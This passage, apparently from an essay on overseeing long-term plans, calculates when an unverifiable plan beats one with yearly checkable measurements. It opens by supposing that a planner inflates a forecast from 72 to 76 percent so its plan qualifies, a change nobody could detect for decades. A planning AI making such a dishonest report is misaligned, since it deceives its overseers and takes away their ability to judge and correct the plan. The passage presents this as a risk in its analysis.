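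They also depend on honest forecasts. If plan A's planner raised its third forecast from 72 to 76 percent, both plans would qualify, and nobody could check the change for decades. The choice would then depend on how likely it is that a plan has a hidden flaw. Suppose that plan A is worth 100 if it works and plan B is worth 80, and that a flaw in either would cost 1,000 if nobody stopped it. Suppose also that plan B's yearly measurements would reveal four out of five flaws early enough to limit the loss to 50. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, the expected values are

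plan A: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

plan B: 80(1 − *p*) − (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000)*p* = 80 − 320*p*

Plan A is better only if *p* is below about 2.6 percent, and people who can't follow the plan have no good way to tell whether it is. But if the measurements would reveal only one flaw in five, plan A would be better up to about 9.5 percent. If they would reveal none, plan A would be better whatever the risk, because plan B would fail just as badly and achieve less when it worked.
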